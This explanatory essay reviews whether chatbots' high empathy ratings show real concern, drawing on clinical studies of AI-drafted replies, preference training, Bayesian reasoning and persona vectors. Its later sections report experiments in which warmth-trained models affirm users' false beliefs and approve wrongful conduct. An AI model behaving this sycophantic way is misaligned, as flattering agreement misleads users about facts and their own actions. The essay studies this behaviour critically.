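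| Outcome | PreA used alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of specialist consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Physicians' rating of care coordination | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Patients who had help from staff did about as well as those who used PreA alone. This is far better evidence about care than another set of blind ratings, because the patients had their own problems and went on to see a doctor. But it isn't evidence about empathy, because communication may have felt easier if the specialist already had a good summary or the patient had just practised explaining the problem. Consultations were also 1.27 minutes shorter, but partly because patients had already spent time answering the chatbot's questions.

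### Workload, symptoms and adherence

Hospitals adopted AI drafts mainly to save clinicians time, and several have measured whether the drafts do so. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) compared 52 primary care physicians who were given drafts, about half of them later than the rest, with a control group of 70. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, the physicians given drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

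Physicians in that study disagreed about the tone of the AI drafts. Some disliked drafts that were "overly nice", while one enjoyed the empathic wording and said "it makes me feel better sending it". In the examples, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries and rewrote much of the substance. A patient who finds a doctor's reply unusually kind may therefore be responding to words the AI wrote.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a similar result for time at a hospital outside the English-speaking world. Clinicians there used the draft as a template for 58% of messages and wrote faster when they kept much of it. But they took longer to read and decide what to do, probably because they had to check the draft against the patient's record, and this cancelled out the time saved.

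Clinicians' own impressions are more favourable. Cavalier and colleagues cite a Stanford pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, in which surveys showed lower task load and burnout. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also reports that many clinicians felt less burdened, although measured time savings were inconsistent, few clinicians used the drafts in live pilots, and nearly all drafts needed editing. Feeling less burdened may be valuable even if the drafts save no time, particularly for someone who dreads starting from an empty page.

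Evidence on patients' health is much scarcer. Howcroft and colleagues note in their review that empathic care can reduce pain and distress, but the research behind this concerns care from people, so it doesn't show that adding sympathetic sentences to a message has the same effect. The reply comparisons by Small, Kim, Cavalier and their colleagues did not measure symptoms or whether anyone took their medicine, and the trial in Shenzhen took no measurements after the patient left the desk. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, whose search ran to March 2025, found no randomised trials of how these tools affect communication between physicians and patients, and no study of long-term trust.

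In the review's one result on comprehension, patients scored 7.98 out of 10 with pathology reports that GPT-4 had simplified and 5.23 with the originals. Understanding a report could help patients follow treatment, but it is a different benefit from feeling cared for.

The nearest evidence on adherence is what people say they would do. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues in 2024, readers were less willing to follow advice when its label mentioned AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when offered a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers, 18.5% of those who read "AI" advice saved it, compared with 19.3% of those who read "physician" advice. The participants had no illness to treat and the link led nowhere, so neither result shows whether patients would follow a prescription.

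## What rated empathy shows about the author's dispositions

A reader who finds a reply caring may conclude that its author cares. That conclusion depends on three claims. The rating must reflect empathetic wording, not just the reply's length or the reader's general approval. The author must have used that wording out of concern for the person asking. And the concern must continue after the message, because dispositional empathy is a lasting tendency.

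Empathy ratings partly reflect a reply's wording. Readers seem to respond to features such as validation and active listening, but their ratings also vary with their overall opinion of the reply. It is harder to conclude from the ratings that the author felt concern, because that depends on how often an author without concern would have written the same words.

### Why warm words from a person mean something

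A kind message takes time to write. At 40 words a minute, a person would need more than five minutes to type 211 words, the average length of ChatGPT's replies in the 2023 Reddit comparison. Someone who doesn't care about the person asking has little reason to take that time. People also give their attention selectively. If a friend answers one message at length and leaves ten others unread, the person who got the answer can infer something about how much the friend values them.

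Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argued that a chatbot's replies don't signal that the recipient is uniquely important, because the chatbot gives up nothing to produce them. Perry develops the idea in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). When a person responds with empathy, the recipient comes to expect more closeness and commitment from them in future. Someone who listened patiently on Tuesday, for example, will probably answer the phone on Friday. Perry thinks empathy becomes a weaker signal of future closeness and commitment when it is "cheap, automated, or outsourced", and that people therefore give lower ratings to replies they believe an AI has edited.

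Perry (2026) provides some experimental support in a conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*. In experiments that varied the effort of the person telling a story and the person responding, perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

Perry is explaining what recipients value, but her point also bears on what they can reasonably infer. A sign of concern is informative when people without concern find it harder to give. A language model can produce a sympathetic sentence in the same fraction of a second whether or not it has anything like concern, and it will give the next user a similar one. A chatbot's warm reply is evidence that it will give more warm replies, at any hour, but not that it would give anything up for the user.

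Readers have to estimate a writer's effort from the text. In the experiments where people chose between a human and an AI, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the human writers. A long, orderly reply is a fair sign of time spent when a person wrote it, but not when a chatbot did. Readers can also underestimate a writer's concern. The physicians on r/AskDocs scored badly for empathy, but they were answering strangers without pay, which is some evidence of concern even if their answers were curt. The empathy ratings didn't take this into account.

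Even among people, the link between trait empathy and ratings may be loose. In the two Brazilian studies, physicians' descriptions of their own empathy had almost no relation to their patients' ratings. Suppose trait empathy and ratings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*. The chance that an author with an above-average rating also has above-average trait empathy is then

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

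A correlation of 0.3 would make that chance 60%. The correlation of 0.01 in one of the Brazilian studies makes it 50.3%, barely better than a coin toss.

The physicians may have misjudged their own trait empathy, so observers may still be able to detect it. In a better test, friends or colleagues would describe the writers, and strangers would rate what the writers wrote.

### How chatbots come to write this way

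Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, including plenty of condolences and advice. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, told the Association for Psychological Science that the result is "a synthesis of human empathy". He compares it to the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906, hundreds of people at a livestock fair guessed a cow's weight, and the average was very close because their errors cancelled out. In Thornton's view, training a model on many human messages similarly evens out the faults of individual ones.

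The chatbots' higher empathy ratings fit the template that researchers found in models' supportive replies, but the template can't be the whole explanation. A model that had only learned to predict human text would probably follow a post on r/AskDocs with the kind of answer such posts usually get, and the physicians' answers there scored low for empathy.

Preference training probably explains much of the difference. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies so that the scores predict these choices. A common formula is

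chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Finally, developers adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. Suppose raters choose a reply with a sympathetic opening over an otherwise equally good one 62% of the time. The reward model will learn to add about 0.5 to the score for such an opening, and the chatbot will learn to write more of them.

The raters and the reward model in this procedure evaluate only the text, not why the chatbot produced it, so a caring system and an indifferent one would earn the same score for the same sentence. The same is true of blind raters in an empathy study.

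Instructions can make a chatbot's replies even warmer. In the Shenzhen hospital trial, the researchers did this for GPT-3.5 with a prompt that included polite sample answers. Those samples did not make GPT-3.5 a more caring system, so the empathy score does not measure a disposition.

A chatbot's warm wording gives little reason to infer that it feels concern, because its training explains the wording without assuming concern. The training doesn't prove that the chatbot lacks concern, though. People also learn sympathetic phrases from others and earn approval by using them, and they can still mean what they say.

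### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little a warm reply should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks a chatbot is equally likely to care about its users or to be indifferent to them. Suppose also that a caring system would write warmly 95% of the time, and an indifferent one 90% of the time because of its training. All these numbers are invented. After one warm reply, the probability that the system cares is

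(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.51

The reply moved the person's belief from 50% to 51%. Someone who started at 10% would end at 10.5%, and someone who started at 90% would end at 90.5%, so people who disagreed beforehand would still disagree.

The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the chance that a caring system would write this way (95%) divided by the chance that an uncaring one would (90%), or about 1.06. A ratio of 1 would leave the starting belief unchanged, so the 95% isn't evidence of caring unless the other percentage is lower. The table applies the same calculation to other authors, again with invented numbers and a starting belief of 50%.

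| Author | Writes warmly if caring | Writes warmly if indifferent | Belief after a warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained on raters' preferences | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Busy doctor, free to write as they like | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Doctor whose clinic requires a sympathetic opening | 95% | 90% | 51% |

The caring doctor writes warmly less often than either kind of chatbot, but a warm message from the doctor is much better evidence of caring, so a chatbot's higher average rating doesn't show that it cares more. The third row shows that a clinic can make its doctors' warm messages just as uninformative as a chatbot's.

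A cold reply from the chatbot would be stronger evidence than a warm one. With these numbers, an indifferent chatbot writes coldly twice as often as a caring one, so a cold reply would lower the probability that the chatbot cares from 50% to 33%.

More warm replies may not add evidence that a chatbot cares. If each reply were independent evidence, ten in a row would raise the probability of caring to 63%. But the same training shaped all of a chatbot's replies. Suppose instead that 95% of caring systems and 90% of indifferent ones always write warmly, and that the rest never do. The first warm reply then shows that the system always writes warmly, so later replies add no evidence about whether it cares. Rating 195 replies instead of ten would measure a chatbot's style more precisely, but it wouldn't show any more about its concern.

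A reply would be stronger evidence that a chatbot cares if an indifferent system would seldom produce it, for instance because nobody had trained the system to write such replies or because they went against what raters reward. This is hard to quantify because researchers have no agreed set of caring and indifferent chatbots to compare.

### Training models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made models sound warmer and measured what else changed. They used five models from 2024: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o.

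The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes how researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They prompted it to write messages "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend". They then trained each model on the full set of rewritten replies twice. The trained models scored higher for warmth than the originals, both with human raters and on an automatic measure of whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said".

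Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warmth-trained versions of each model on questions with known answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also added sentences about the user's feelings or beliefs to the same questions.

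| Addition to the question | Warm models' extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points. That is higher than the average for plain questions and probably applies to the harder conditions and the more affected models.

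The errors could be friendly in tone. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". One test question was who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The warm version of Mistral Small apologised for an earlier "mix-up", thanked the user for pointing it out and named John Swinney, but the correct answer is Alex Salmond. The printed question mentions no mix-up.

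Several checks suggest that the warm style itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on one test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjustment for length.

The most useful control was a set of "cold" versions of three of the models, trained on the same conversations in a direct, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold versions also help address a possible flaw in the method, since GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes when it rewrote the replies. According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold texts by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most such mistakes would have ended up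 in both sets. Prompting models to be warm, without further training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

In this experiment, the warm models sounded more like a close friend but gave worse information, especially to users who said they were sad. A disposition to care should have made them more careful with those users. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also soften hard truths and tell white lies to preserve a bond, so agreeing with a sad person doesn't by itself show indifference. But a friend who cared would be unlikely to encourage a false belief about heart attacks.

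The result also suggests that warm wording is not wholly superficial, because the researchers intended to change only the models' style, but the models also became more agreeable about facts. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this because friendliness in human writing often goes together with avoiding disagreement. They also suggest that raters in preference training may reward warmth over correctness. In models like these, warm wording may therefore be evidence of a disposition to please people rather than to look after them.

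It is uncertain how far this applies to the chatbots people use now. Companies may balance warmth and accuracy better with more elaborate training, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that users may rarely combine a sad confession with a factual question. But they believe many makers of companion apps will use methods as simple as theirs.

### Higher marks for agreement

People who ask for emotional support often want to know whether they behaved well, which is harder to check than a factual answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that approve too readily of what users have done, which they call social sycophancy.

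Researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, thousands of requests for advice. Some were Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the top human answer, a user explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

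According to the paper, models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did across the advice questions and the Reddit posts. The 49% figure seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which were typically under a third of the replies to general advice questions.

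Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to approve or disapprove. The table shows how much approval changed the ratings on seven-point scales.

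| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

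The integrity ratings come close to a direct test of whether people can infer a chatbot's disposition from its text. The researchers had set the chatbot to approve regardless of what the participant had done, so its approval was not evidence of its integrity. Participants nevertheless took the approval as a sign of good character, and often described such chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The approving replies also left them less inclined to apologise.

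The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people marking down a chatbot that criticised them. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Participants rated quality and trust rather than empathy, so the results apply only indirectly to the empathy studies.

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied style separately from approval. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect of its own on any rating. Approval raised the ratings in either style, although its effect on trust in the adviser's integrity was smaller when the style was warm. High empathy ratings in other studies may therefore partly reflect validation, which tells people that their reactions make sense, and not only friendly phrasing. That makes the ratings even weaker evidence of concern, because someone who cares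 about a person will sometimes have to tell them that they behaved badly.

In the second experiment, as in other label experiments, participants trusted a reply more when it was labeled as written by a person. But the label didn't significantly change how far the approval swayed their judgment, so trusting a reply less apparently did little to protect them from its influence.

Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. They didn't train a model on these ratings, so their experiments can't establish this, but the results suggest that such training would push models in that direction.

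### Useful without a caring author

Chatbots' expressions of empathy could still improve human welfare by making people feel understood and cared for, as *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues. The four researchers agreed on this despite their past disagreements about empathy and its value.

They compare chatbots to fictional characters, who can move people even when those people know the characters don't exist. In their own informal tests, ChatGPT didn't seem to tire of expressing empathy or to favour one ethnic or religious group over another, as people often do. They also want companies to tell users when an AI is replying, because they consider it manipulative not to.

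Inzlicht and colleagues base their case on how empathetic messages affect the recipient. If a kind message calms someone the night before an operation, the person is calmer whether or not the message's author cared, and a recorded message might do the same. They expressly decline to debate whether a language model can be empathic. So even if they are right that expressed empathy is useful, this leaves open whether its author is disposed to care.

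Two of the advantages that Inzlicht and colleagues describe weaken the inference from rated empathy to the chatbot's dispositions. It is convenient for people who need support that a chatbot never tires and treats everyone alike. But a person's attention is informative because it takes effort and is given selectively, which isn't true of a chatbot's. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge the problem from the recipient's side. Citing Perry, they say that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, and leave this as an open question for research.

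They also warn that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit people close to them. A chatbot's usefulness over a longer period therefore depends partly on whether it will sometimes disagree, and a score for how caring one message sounds gives little information about that.

### No evidence of indifference either

For the same reason, the ratings don't show that chatbots are indifferent or mean harm. If caring and indifferent systems write almost equally warmly, warm replies are poor evidence for either view. The Association for Psychological Science's article states flatly that language models "do not care whether a user is suffering". That may be true, but the claim rests on a view of what language models are, and the rating studies neither support nor weaken it. The warm models' errors don't suggest ill will either, since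 training on friendly text, rather than an intention to deceive, can explain why a model agrees with a sad user's mistake.

Rating a system's prose can't show whether it feels anything, which is partly a philosophical question. But researchers can test its behaviour for another kind of empathy, which is reliably working out what a user needs and acting on it.

Researchers can look for evidence of care in cases where helping a user conflicts with pleasing them, for example when the user was wrong in a quarrel or has a comforting but dangerous belief about a medicine. An indifferent system trained to win approval should give the unwelcome answer less often than a caring one, so giving that answer would be better evidence than a warm tone, unless developers had specifically trained the system to give it. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human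 Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes a technique called persona vectors. Researchers start from a description of a trait, record the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other. They can then monitor the resulting pattern, or add or subtract it to strengthen or suppress the trait. A pattern taken from caring replies might reflect only caring vocabulary, so they would also have to check whether changing it affects what the model does for a user who needs an unwelcome answer.
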